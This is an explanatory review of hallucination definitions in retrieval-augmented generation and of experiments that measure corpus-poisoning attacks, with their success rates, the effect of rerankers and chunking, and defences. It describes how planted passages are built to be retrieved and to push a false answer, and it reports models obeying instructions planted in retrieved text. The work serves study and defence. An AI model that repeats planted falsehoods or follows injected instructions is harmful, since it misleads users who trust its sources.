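# Manipulated sources, fabricated answers and the measurement of grounding in retrieval-augmented generation

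## What counts as a hallucination when a model answers from retrieved sources?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for each question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. The model can draw on a firm's internal files, a database of court decisions or a web page from this morning, even if none of that text was in its training data. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name, and legal research services and company assistants now rely on it.

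Retrieval-augmented generation was appealing partly because people hoped it would curb hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that have no basis. But relying on documents also creates a new way for answers to go wrong. Anyone who can add or alter a document in the collection may be able to change what the system answers. The answer can then match its source in every detail and still be false, and researchers disagree on whether to call that a hallucination.

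### From documents to answer

*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into an offline phase and an online one. In the offline phase, before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers a corpus (the documents the system can fetch) and cuts each document into short passages called chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The vectors go into an index. Lewis and colleagues used a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words.

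When a question arrives, a component called the retriever searches the index for the passages most likely to help. In the 2020 system it turned the question *x* into a vector q(*x*), compared that with the vector d(*z*) of each chunk *z*, and gave the chunk a probability

p(*z* | *x*) ∝ exp( d(*z*) · q(*x*) )

so that the chunk with the largest dot product came first. The retriever passes on only the top *k* chunks, and Lewis and colleagues trained their system with *k* at 5 or 10. Some retrievers do without learned vectors. BM25, an older method still in use, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question.

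Comparing ready-made vectors or counting words is fast but coarse, so many systems add a reranker, a slower model that examines a shortlist more closely and reorders it by relevance. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) tests a pipeline in which BM25 picks 1,000 passages out of 21 million and a reranker reduces them to ten. Those ten form the context, the retrieved passages that the system gives, along with the question, to the model that writes the answer.

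A model given retrieved sources can still use its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone. Lewis and colleagues saw their system combine retrieved and parametric knowledge within a single sentence. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it relied on one particular passage to start a book title but needed no particular passage to finish it. The underlying model could also complete the title without retrieval.

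### Why retrieval looked like a cure

The argument for RAG is that a model should answer more accurately when it can consult documents. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, gives the example of asking a model what year a court case was decided. Without documents, the model has to reconstruct the year from its training and may give a plausible but wrong one if the case is obscure. With RAG, the retriever finds the case record and the model can copy the year from it.

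The operator can also update the system without retraining it, by changing its documents. Lewis and colleagues tested this on 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. The system's answers largely followed the index it was given. With an index from the matching year, it named the right holder about 70% of the time. It was right 12% of the time when it used the 2018 index to answer questions about the leaders of 2016, and 4% of the time when it used the 2016 index for those of 2018.

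In an early test, human evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and judged the RAG model's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs, and the clue from the model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) reported in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* that retrieval cut hallucinated chatbot responses by over 60%. Both results come from models that are tiny by present standards. In early 2024, an executive at Thomson Reuters told an interviewer that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero".

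Models do worse on harder tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used 950 multi-turn conversations on law, medicine, research and coding. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. In many of the remaining errors, the model cited a real and suitable source for a detail that the source does not contain, which is easy to miss.

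All of this concerns systems whose documents have not been manipulated. Lewis and colleagues listed the system's "human-writable" external memory as an advantage, but they also warned that no knowledge source is likely ever to be entirely factual. Together, these properties leave the system open to manipulation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that an attacker can succeed by changing only the external content, without touching the model or the user's prompt.

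### Grounded is not the same as true

An answer is grounded, or "faithful" in many papers, if the context supports it, even if the context is false. An answer is factual if it is true, so a factual answer may not be grounded.

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the Harwick Bridge opened in 1932 and a passage in the corpus gives that year. Someone then plants a second passage giving 1938. A user asks when the bridge opened.

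| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "1932", with the clean passage in the context | "1938", with the planted passage in the context |
| **Not grounded** | "1932" from memory, with only the planted passage in the context | "1941", which no passage gives |

Errors in the "1938" cell can occur without an attacker. *Hallucination-Free?* describes a research tool that based an answer on a real court decision and linked to it correctly. The decision discussed *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court has since overturned, and the tool repeated the outdated law. The study rates such errors as potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer can catch them only by opening the source, reading it and judging its authority.

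The opposite case, an answer that is true but ungrounded, also occurs. On one standard set of questions, the 2020 system correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of these answers may have drawn on clues in the passages, but a system that could only copy answers from the passages would have scored zero.

"1941" is a fabrication, a false statement that no passage in the context supports. Avoiding fabrication seems to be a separate skill from reading documents well. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) tested 33 models on synthetic business documents and found that models good at locating facts in the text might still invent facts that were not there.

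The reply "the sources disagree" does not fit in the table because it gives no date, but it may well be the best reply if both passages are in the context. One passage would then support a bare "1932" or "1938" and the other would contradict it, so whether that answer counts as grounded depends on the rule for handling conflicts.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

The usual terms come from research on automatic summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) used "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the document does not support. A hallucination was intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the document and extrinsic if it added material from elsewhere. It is now common to say that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified against it, as the survey *Large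 Language Models Hallucination* (2025) does.

The two terms divide up the bottom row of the table without regard to whether the answer is true. If the planted passage is the only one in the context, the answer "1932" contradicts it and is therefore an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is correct. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the context says that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. If the model names the bridge's engineer and no passage mentions one, the name is an extrinsic hallucination, though it might be right. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were wrong, but they studied the summarisers of 2020, and there is little reason to expect the same share from current models.

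When a model accurately copies "1938" from the planted passage, the error is neither an intrinsic nor an extrinsic hallucination. Summarisation researchers treat the source document as the authority, so they didn't need a term for a faithful copy of a false source.

Even these two terms have shifted in meaning. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data and counts unsupported additions to a given text as intrinsic. Two papers that report rates of "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore have measured different things.

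### One word for several cells

The word "hallucination" on its own is even less settled. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark up nearly 18,000 responses from 2023 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They counted information that was not in the passages as hallucination even if it might be true, on the grounds that models often get such details wrong and RAG applications usually forbid them. A separate tag marks the possibly true cases so that others can exclude them from the count. Bang and colleagues also judge a model's answer against its context. In their example, a model hallucinates if it answers "Paris" when the document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars.

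Fan and colleagues use a more lenient definition, under which a statement is a hallucination only if neither the context nor the model's parametric knowledge supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination, as well as any correct answer that cites a source that does not support it. With only the planted passage in the context, these definitions classify the three dates as follows.

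| Is it a hallucination? | "1938" from the planted passage | "1932" from memory | "1941" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| *Hallucination-Free?* | Yes | Only if it cites the planted passage | Yes |

Definitions of hallucination agree only that fabrication counts. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), for example, includes redundant citations and refusals to answer answerable questions.

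The definition of hallucination can greatly change the reported rate. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested a system built on GPT-5 on questions about European data protection law. They found hallucinations in 36.2% of its answers when they counted unsupported claims, and in 5.3% when they counted only contradicted claims. The two measures follow different earlier methods, so the gap can't be attributed to unsupported claims alone. For another GPT-5 system, tested on Luxembourg civil law, the supposedly narrower definition, which counts only contradicted claims, gave the higher rate, 16.6% against 8.3%.

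*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces such disagreements to choices that papers leave unstated. Any test for hallucination needs a reference world that fixes what is true, a statement of how much of that world the model can access, and a "conflict policy" for when sources disagree. The paper's opening example is a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model that replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address has contradicted its source, so a summarisation researcher might call the reply a hallucination. A researcher in general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

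Spelling out the choices helps, but it does not settle how to treat poisoned sources. In their worked example for RAG, Liu and colleagues let retrieved documents override the model's memory, but they also stipulate that those documents are factually correct. A planted passage violates that condition. If the policy still applies, the model that correctly answers "1932" has hallucinated, while the model that repeats the planted "1938" has not.

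### What a planted passage can do to an answer

A poisoned passage is one that someone has planted or altered to make the system give a particular false answer, called the target answer (here "1938"). Lee and Kim sort the system's responses into four mutually exclusive outcomes. A response is gold if it gives the correct answer, a hijack if it gives the target answer, an abstention if it declines to answer (for example, "the sources disagree"), and drift if it gives any other answer. The attack success rate measures only hijacks, as a share of the questions tested.

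A drift rate is a poor measure of fabrication, partly because these outcomes do not exactly match the cells of the table. The answer "1941" is both drift and a fabrication, but if the model repeats a misprint, "1923", from a third passage in the corpus, that answer is also drift, even though it is grounded. Scoring also adds noise, because Lee and Kim compare each answer with lists of accepted wordings and a correct answer in an unlisted form counts as drift. A more lenient comparison raised measured accuracy by 4.6 to 13.4 percentage points. Even with no poison in the corpus, 31.7% of the answers from Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, counted as drift in one pipeline.

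We don't yet know how often the planted passage leads the system to answer "1938" about the bridge, or whether the conflict ever leads it to a date nobody planted, such as "1941". It is also unclear whether a grounding score, which measures how much of an answer its context supports, would fall when the attack works. It might not, because the planted passage explicitly supports "1938".

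## How does an experiment test whether a planted source changes the answer?

To learn how often a system would repeat a planted false answer such as "1938", researchers attack a system they control. They choose questions with short, checkable answers and pick a false target answer for each. They write passages that support the target answers and add them to the corpus. Then they ask the system the questions and count the replies that give the target answer.

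Most such experiments follow a design that Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *PoisonedRAG*. Suppose there are *M* questions. Write *Q*ᵢ for a question, *R*ᵢ for its target answer, *D* for the clean corpus and Γ for the planted passages. The retriever searches the combined corpus *D* ∪ Γ and picks a context, E(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ). The attack success rate (ASR) is then

ASR = (1/*M*) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(*Q*ᵢ; E(*Q*ᵢ; *D* ∪ Γ)) = *R*ᵢ ]

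where 1[…] equals 1 if the model's answer matches the target answer and 0 if it does not. The formula is simple, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as a match, which questions to include, and what to do about target answers that would have appeared without any attack. Any one of these decisions can shift the result by 15 percentage points or more.

### What the attacker knows

Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a few passages to the corpus, for example by editing Wikipedia, but cannot read the rest of the corpus or query the language model. They test a "white-box" attacker, who has the retriever's parameters, and a "black-box" attacker, who can neither inspect nor query the retriever. The white-box version is realistic if the operator uses a publicly available retriever. Their figures below are for the black-box attacker unless marked otherwise.

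Even the black-box attacker knows the exact question that the user will ask. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks, and all seven that aim at a particular false answer rely on this knowledge. Real users word their questions in many ways. To check how much this matters, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions after they had planted the passages. ASR fell by 6 to 12 points on their three question sets, so the attack depends only modestly on the wording.

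### The two conditions a planted passage must meet

For a planted passage to change the answer, the retriever must select it and the passage must lead the model to the target answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. They test the generation condition by giving the model the planted passage as its only context, reasoning that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

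Each planted passage had one part to attract the retriever and another to assert the false answer, so the two could be tested separately. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the attracting part alone filled the whole context but produced an attack success rate (ASR) of only 3%. With the assertion alone, 48% of the planted passages reached the context and the ASR was 69%. With both parts, the ASR was 97%.

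An ordinary false statement on the right subject is sometimes enough to meet the retrieval condition. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one text, the bare assertions reached the context 99% of the time, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100%.

An attack succeeds only if the retriever returns the planted passage and the model follows it, so a low attack success rate (ASR) may mean that either step failed. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which studies systems that write software from retrieved code, distinguishes these cases by reporting a retrieval success rate alongside the ASR. It counts an attack as successful only if the poisoned item was in the final context and the generated code contains the weakness the attacker chose, since a model can repair or ignore poisoned code that has been retrieved.

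### The PoisonedRAG results

For each of three question sets, Zou and colleagues drew ten closed questions (questions with a specific factual answer) at random and repeated the draw ten times, which gave 100 questions per set. They used GPT-4 to generate a target answer for each question and checked that it differed from the correct one. They planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023, answered the questions.

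| Question set | Passages in the clean corpus | Correct answers without attack | ASR | Planted share of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO (Bing searches) | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% | 89% |

The attack success rate was between 88% and 98% on seven other models of the same generation, including GPT-4. The samples are small, but the rates are so high that sampling error doesn't matter much. A measured rate of 97% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate of about 92% to 99%.

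Zou and colleagues also asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target. Planted passages appeared in the context for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers. An operator who spot-checked the system would probably not notice the attack.

The last column shows that planted passages filled nearly all of the context, even though there were only five among millions. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test shows whether a model goes along with the attacker's text, not whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. Most of these trials included hardly any conflicting evidence.

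A separate test by Zou and colleagues shows how much this matters. They fixed the number of planted passages among the five in the context.

| Planted passages out of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

With one planted passage and four others, the attack success rate (ASR) was about half the headline figure. It also fell when the system retrieved more passages. With 50 passages in the context, at most five of them planted, the ASR on HotpotQA dropped from 99% to 41%, which is still high for so few planted passages.

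Zhang and colleagues studied the same question by adding correct passages to the corpus instead. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On Natural Questions, the attack success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11% when they added five correct passages per question, and to 3% when they added 30. Much of this fall occurred because the retriever selected the new passages in place of the planted ones, which then never reached the context. They had also worded the new passages to match the questions closely, which genuine documents would not always do.

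Zhang and colleagues started from an ASR of 62%, well below the original 97%, even though they ran the original study's code. The planted passages reached the context just as often as before, so the difference lay in the generation condition. A language model writes the planted passages, and GPT-4o-mini seems to have written less persuasive ones. When Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write them instead, the ASR against GPT-4o-mini rose to 84%. The ASR therefore depends on the model that writes the planted passages as well as the model that answers the question.

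That does not explain the whole difference. When GPT-4 both wrote the passages and answered the questions, as in one of the original tests, Zhang and colleagues measured 80% where Zou and colleagues had reported 97%. The two teams used different questions and different ways of recognising a target answer.

### What counts as giving the target answer

Zou and colleagues used substring matching, which counts an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the reply. This takes little compute and works even when the reply is a full sentence. For example, "The bridge opened in 1938" matches the target "1938".

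The researchers also graded the replies by hand. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate was 97% by substring matching and 92% by human grading. The largest gap was 96% against 88%, for the small open-weight model Vicuna-7B under the white-box attack. For PaLM 2, human grading gave the slightly higher rate, 98% against 97%. In one reply where the two methods disagreed, GPT-4 said the target answer was true only in a fictional world and then gave the correct answer, but substring matching counted the reply as a success. In another, GPT-4 wrote "two" where the target answer was "2", and substring matching missed a real success.

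Zou and colleagues rightly considered these gaps minor in their experiment, but the gaps grow when a model has conflicting passages to discuss. Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested this in *Prevented is Not Protected* with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, and one planted passage per HotpotQA question. The target answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, classified only 35 of the replies as endorsing it and nine more as uncertain.

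Dahal and Xiong then added TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and has the model resolve contradictions. The number of target answers found by substring matching stayed at 60, but the number of endorsements counted by the judge fell from 35 to 11. They read the 20 replies in which the defence had apparently introduced a target answer, and in 14 of them the model mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. Substring matching thus penalises a system for warning the user, because it counts a reply such as "It opened in 1932, and the record giving 1938 is wrong" as a successful attack.

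To check whether a reply gives the target answer, *InceptionRAG* (2026) accepts paraphrases as well as the exact wording, so "two" would count as a match for "2". *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) looks for the target answer only in the first sentence of the reply. This may exclude some later discussion of the planted claim, but it would also miss a reply that first gives the target answer in a later sentence.

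Another variant counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains the target answer and not the correct one. *PURPOSE* (2026) points out two problems with this rule. A hedged reply such as "either 1932 or 1938" counts as a failed attack, although the user now doubts a true fact. The rule also fails when one answer contains the other. If the correct answer is "York" and the target is "New York", any reply that gives the target also contains the correct string. *PURPOSE* uses a judge model that counts hedged replies towards the ASR. Korn also uses a judge model, but counts a reply only if it conveys the target answer and does not give the correct one, so the two studies can score the same hedged reply differently.

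Judge models seem accurate enough for this task when the reply is clear. For *ToxicRAG* (2026), three researchers labelled 300 replies, and the judge's verdict matched their majority verdict on 285. The judge made errors in both directions, so its count of successful attacks was within three per hundred of the human count on every question set. A manual check of 150 verdicts in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) found 98% of them correct. Dahal and Xiong's audit was less reassuring because the judge gave no definite verdict on endorsement in 26 cases, though it matched the human label in 64 of the 69 where it did.

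### Would the target answer have appeared anyway?

The model might have given some of the target answers without the planted passages, so even a perfectly counted attack success rate (ASR) does not show that the passages caused them. Researchers check this by asking the same questions with the clean corpus.

Dahal and Xiong compared Llama-3-8B's replies before and after planting passages. On HotpotQA, the target answer appeared in 17 of the 100 replies before planting and in 96 after they planted five passages per question. Only 79 of those 96 were new, but a plain attack success rate (ASR) would include them all. The overcount was much smaller on Natural Questions, where 90 of the 92 target answers were new. These counts are based on substring matches, so some of the 17 replies may have mentioned the target answer without giving it as their answer.

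Other researchers remove unsuitable questions before the attack begins. Zhang and colleagues put 500 candidate questions to the clean system and discarded any that already produced the target answer. Korn removed 229 questions because the supposedly false target was also a plausible correct answer, so a system that gave it would not necessarily have made a mistake.

Dahal and Xiong also ran the test in reverse, removing the planted passages from the context and asking again. Of the 79 new target answers on HotpotQA, 74 disappeared, as did 87 of the 90 on Natural Questions. The researchers did not replace the removed passages, so a model that had received five planted passages now received no passages, whereas clean retrieval would have given it five genuine ones. The difference matters because a planted passage can do harm both by introducing a false claim and by taking a place that a true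 passage might have had.

A run on the clean corpus also shows which questions the system can answer without an attack. If it already gets a question wrong, a wrong answer under attack is little evidence that the planted source had an effect. Korn reports the same experiment with four different denominators. The system used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and retrieved ten passages per question. Korn planted one plainly written false passage for each question and made no special effort to get the retriever to select it.

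| Questions counted | ASR |
|---|---|
| All 921 | 32.8% |
| Those for which the retriever picked the planted passage | 52.1% |
| Those the system answered correctly with the clean corpus | 30.7% |
| Those that meet both conditions | 49.3% |

The retriever picked the planted passage for about 61.5% of the questions, which accounts for most of the difference among the four figures. All four are valid. An operator who wants to know how often such a passage would mislead users needs the 32.8%, and a developer who wants to know how well the model resists a false passage it has been given needs the 49.3%. If one study reports 33% on the first measure and another reports 49% on the second, the difference doesn't show that the second study's system is weaker.

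### What the model knew beforehand

A third kind of control is to ask the questions without documents. If the model answers a question correctly without documents but incorrectly with them, the error is unlikely to come from a lack of parametric knowledge. Yigit-Sert (2026) built an experiment on this idea in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*.

The experiments described so far were mostly end-to-end runs, in which the researcher adds passages to a corpus and the retriever selects which ones the model receives. Yigit-Sert instead assembled each context in advance. A fixed context guarantees that the retrieval condition is met, so the experiment tests only the generation condition. It also lets the researcher control exactly how much of the context is poisoned. However, it cannot measure how often an attack would succeed in a working system, where the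 retriever might not select the planted passage and chunking or a reranker could also interfere.

Yigit-Sert took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and put them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama answered 49. Yigit-Sert then asked again with three passages in the context, of which none, one, two or all three were poisoned. The parametric override rate (POR) is the share of initially correct answers that the model loses:

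POR = (questions answered correctly without documents but wrongly with them) / (questions answered correctly without documents)

One question asked how many neurons the human brain has. A model answered 86 billion from memory, which is the standard estimate. It answered 97 billion once two of the three passages were poisoned. The reported rates are below, with the number of questions each implies.

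| Context | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three clean passages | 37.8% (28 of 74) | 41.7% (20 of 48) |
| One poisoned, two clean | 41.9% (31 of 74) | 47.9% (23 of 48) |
| Two poisoned, one clean | 45.9% (34 of 74) | 58.3% (28 of 48) |
| Three poisoned passages | 56.8% (42 of 74) | 56.3% (27 of 48) |

GPT-4o abandoned 56.8% of its correct answers when every passage in the context was poisoned, and 37.8% when every passage was clean. The difference of 14 questions, or about 19 percentage points, is a better estimate of the poison's effect than the 56.8% alone.

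That estimate is rough because it rests on only 74 questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 67% for the 56.8%, and from about 28% to 49% for the 37.8%. The two results are not independent, because the questions were the same. If we treat them as independent anyway, the difference of 19 points has an interval from about 3 to 35. If GPT-4o got the same 28 questions wrong both times and 14 more wrong with the poisoned context, the interval narrows to about 10 to 28. We can't tell from the published rates how far the two groups of errors overlapped. Yigit-Sert tested accuracy over all 100 questions and found that the type of context made a statistically significant difference for both models (*p* = 0.004 for GPT-4o and 0.003 for Llama).

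The high error rate with clean passages is probably due more to the passages than to the model. "Clean" here means only that nobody had planted the passage. Yigit-Sert searched Wikipedia using the question together with its correct answer, took the best-matching passages and cut each to three or four sentences. The passages were therefore likely, but not guaranteed, to contain the answer, and Yigit-Sert suggests that noise or incomplete evidence contributed to the errors. Some of the errors may also be due to chance, because Yigit-Sert selected questions that the model had answered correctly once, and it may fail on a second attempt even without documents. Repeating the run without documents would have measured this.

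The Llama figures need more caution. Yigit-Sert states that Llama answered 49 questions correctly without documents, but none of its four reported rates corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 49. All four fit 48 exactly, so one question seems to have been left out of the calculation. This barely changes the rates, but the sample is small. The "sharp break" that Yigit-Sert describes in Llama's results when the second poisoned passage is added is a change of five questions. The gap between fully poisoned and clean contexts is seven questions, or about 15 points, and its confidence interval includes zero if we treat the two results as independent.

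Unlike the ASR, the override rate counts drift and abstentions as well as hijacks, because Yigit-Sert graded each reply by hand and marked it wrong if it contradicted the correct answer or failed to express it. The 14 extra errors may therefore include answers that nobody planted.

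## How often do planted falsehoods get through in realistic systems?

Zou and colleagues measured attack success rates (ASRs) above 90% under conditions that favored the attacker. Each planted passage entered the index in one piece, the user asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for, no reranker checked the retrieved passages, and the corpus often held little else that answered the question. Working systems tend to differ on all of these points, and most of the differences lower the ASR, sometimes to almost zero. Attackers who plan for these differences can reverse much of that drop.

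### Chunking and reworded questions

A planted text that meets both the retrieval condition and the generation condition as a single passage can fail if it is split when the operator cuts documents into chunks. Suppose a planted paragraph begins by naming the Harwick Bridge and ends with the false date, 1938. If the cut falls between the two, the first chunk matches the user's question but doesn't contain the false date. The second chunk contains the date but may not mention the bridge, so the retriever may never select it.

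Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that earlier studies missed this because they often used question sets with documents too short to need splitting. The researchers ran four published attacks, including PoisonedRAG, on a pipeline with chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The retriever passed the top three chunks to Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B, small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. They chose the chunk size and number of chunks that gave the most accurate answers on a validation set, as a sensible operator would. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the best of the four attacks reached an ASR of 54% against the Llama system, even when the question was worded exactly as the attacker expected.

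Rewording the questions cut the success rate of the earlier attacks by a further 40% to 50%. In Zou and colleagues' tests, rewording had lowered it by only 6 to 12 percentage points, perhaps because they planted five passages per question, so the attack could still succeed if one or two dropped out of the context. Hu and colleagues planted only one by default. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar weakness in multi-turn conversations, where the system rewrites the user's latest message using the whole dialogue before it searches. The planted texts, written for the original question, succeeded less often.

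Hu and colleagues then trained a language model to write planted texts that withstand cutting and rewording. These texts reached an ASR of 88% on the same Harry Potter questions and lost only 7% when the wording changed. The ASR stayed between 86% and 92% when other models wrote the answers, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model from 2025. The four older attacks therefore had low success rates more because of their own weaknesses than because the pipeline was safe.

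Chunk size seems to matter less if the planted text isn't split between chunks. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested all 432 combinations of seven settings and found no consistent difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens. They planted freestanding paragraphs that would normally fit into a chunk of either size, so their experiment was unlikely to detect the splitting that occurs at 128 tokens.

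Other settings had clearer effects. Pereira and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate the average change in ASR when an operator changes one setting. The five largest effects were as follows.

| Change to the system | Average change in ASR (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b writes the answer instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 |
| A graph-based retriever replaces BM25 | −14.3 |
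| A retriever with learned vectors replaces BM25 | −7.3 |
| The attacker poisons a second copy of the corpus as well | +6.2 |
| The operator adds a second, clean copy of the corpus | −4.4 |

Gpt-oss and Llama 4 Scout are both open-weight models released in 2025. Gpt-oss abstained less often and gave the target answer more often. The graph-based retriever follows links between related documents instead of relying on similarity alone. Duplicating the corpus helps only if the attacker cannot poison the copy too. Adding a clean copy lowers the attack success rate by 4.4 points, but poisoning that copy raises it by 6.2, so the rate is 1.8 points higher with two poisoned copies than with one.

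These averages come from only 100 pairs of similar questions and hide large differences between question sets. The alternatives to BM25 helped much more on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA. Retrieving five passages instead of two made a planted passage about nine percentage points more likely to reach the context. Zou and colleagues found that a longer context weakened the attack, but they retrieved up to 50 passages, enough to heavily outnumber the planted ones.

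### Rerankers

A reranker can exclude planted passages that the retriever lets through. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, the retriever fetched 100 candidates for each of 500 questions, and a reranker kept the best five. The researchers trained the reranker on 1,000 other questions from the same source, with no poisoned examples. They planted five passages per question and used Llama-3-8B to write the answers. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions with no reranker and with each of two small reranking models, MiniLM and ELECTRA.

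| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Plain false text | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

CorruptRAG-AS presents the correct answer as out of date and the target answer as the update, and CorruptRAG-AK is a more fluent version of the same attack. "Plain false text" states the target answer, with nothing special done to get it retrieved.

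The reranker accounts for only part of these drops. Many attacks get their passages retrieved by including the user's question in the text. Before reranking, the researchers appended the question to every candidate passage, true or false, which removed that advantage. An operator who installs a reranker without this step might see a smaller benefit. The last row of the table fits this explanation, since plain false text had no such advantage and its ASR fell by less than ten points.

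The remaining 34.8% for PoisonedRAG also overstates the damage to correct answers. With MiniLM in place, the system answered 37.4% of the questions correctly on the clean corpus and 28.6% under attack, a loss of 8.8 points. This small model would probably have got most of the hijacked questions wrong anyway. An attacker's chosen answer may still leave a user worse off than a random mistake would.

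Hu and colleagues found that adding a reranker to their pipeline had little effect. The best older attack scored 55%, about the same as before, and their own attack scored 78%. They explain that the order of the passages hardly changes the answer, which suggests that their reranker only reordered passages the model would have received anyway. A reranker that keeps five of 100 candidates can remove a planted passage altogether, so the two results need not conflict.

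*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* also presents a stronger attack designed for systems with rerankers. It reached an ASR of 72.2% against the MiniLM reranker, nearly the same as PoisonedRAG achieved without a reranker.

### Competition from true passages

A planted passage that gets past the retriever and the reranker still has to compete with any true passages in the context. Zhang and colleagues tested all 13 attacks in their benchmark, RAG Security Bench, after adding correct passages to the corpus. PoisonedRAG was among the attacks that became less effective. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the seven attacks that aim at a particular false answer, with the 2024 model GPT-4o-mini writing the answers.

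| Question set | Original corpus | Five correct passages added per question | Thirty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 51–97% | 4–50% | 0–20% |
| HotpotQA | 79–100% | 3–47% | 1–12% |
| MS-MARCO | 63–96% | 7–66% | 2–44% |

CorruptRAG-AK has the highest figure in every column with added passages. It makes each planted passage as persuasive as possible instead of planting many. The other six attacks try to make the system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, their success rates ranged from 0% to 99% with the original corpus, but none exceeded 5% with five more correct passages per question.

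In the original Natural Questions corpus, the retriever usually found only one correct passage among its top five. That is realistic for an obscure subject but not for one that hundreds of web pages cover. The same attack on the same system could therefore succeed easily on a question about a small company and fail on a question about the capital of France.

The choice of model made less difference. Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks against ten models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded. The attack success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 76% for Gemini 2.0, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the bottom at 56%. Claude stood out more when the planted passage contained, instead of a false claim, an instruction to give the target answer. It complied on 65% of questions, and the other nine models complied on 83% to 94%.

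### Defences with and without a guarantee

RAG Security Bench also includes seven defences. The table gives the ASR of two attacks on Natural Questions under six of them, again with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | How it works | PoisonedRAG (black-box) | CorruptRAG-AK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 88% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the text to disrupt the attack | 62% | 83% |
| Perplexity filter | Discards passages with improbable wording | 60% | 89% |
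| InstructRAG | Has the model reason about which passages help | 57% | 62% |
| AstuteRAG | Has the model reconcile the passages with its parametric knowledge | 58% | 69% |
| RobustRAG | Takes a kind of majority vote across passages | 31% | 26% |
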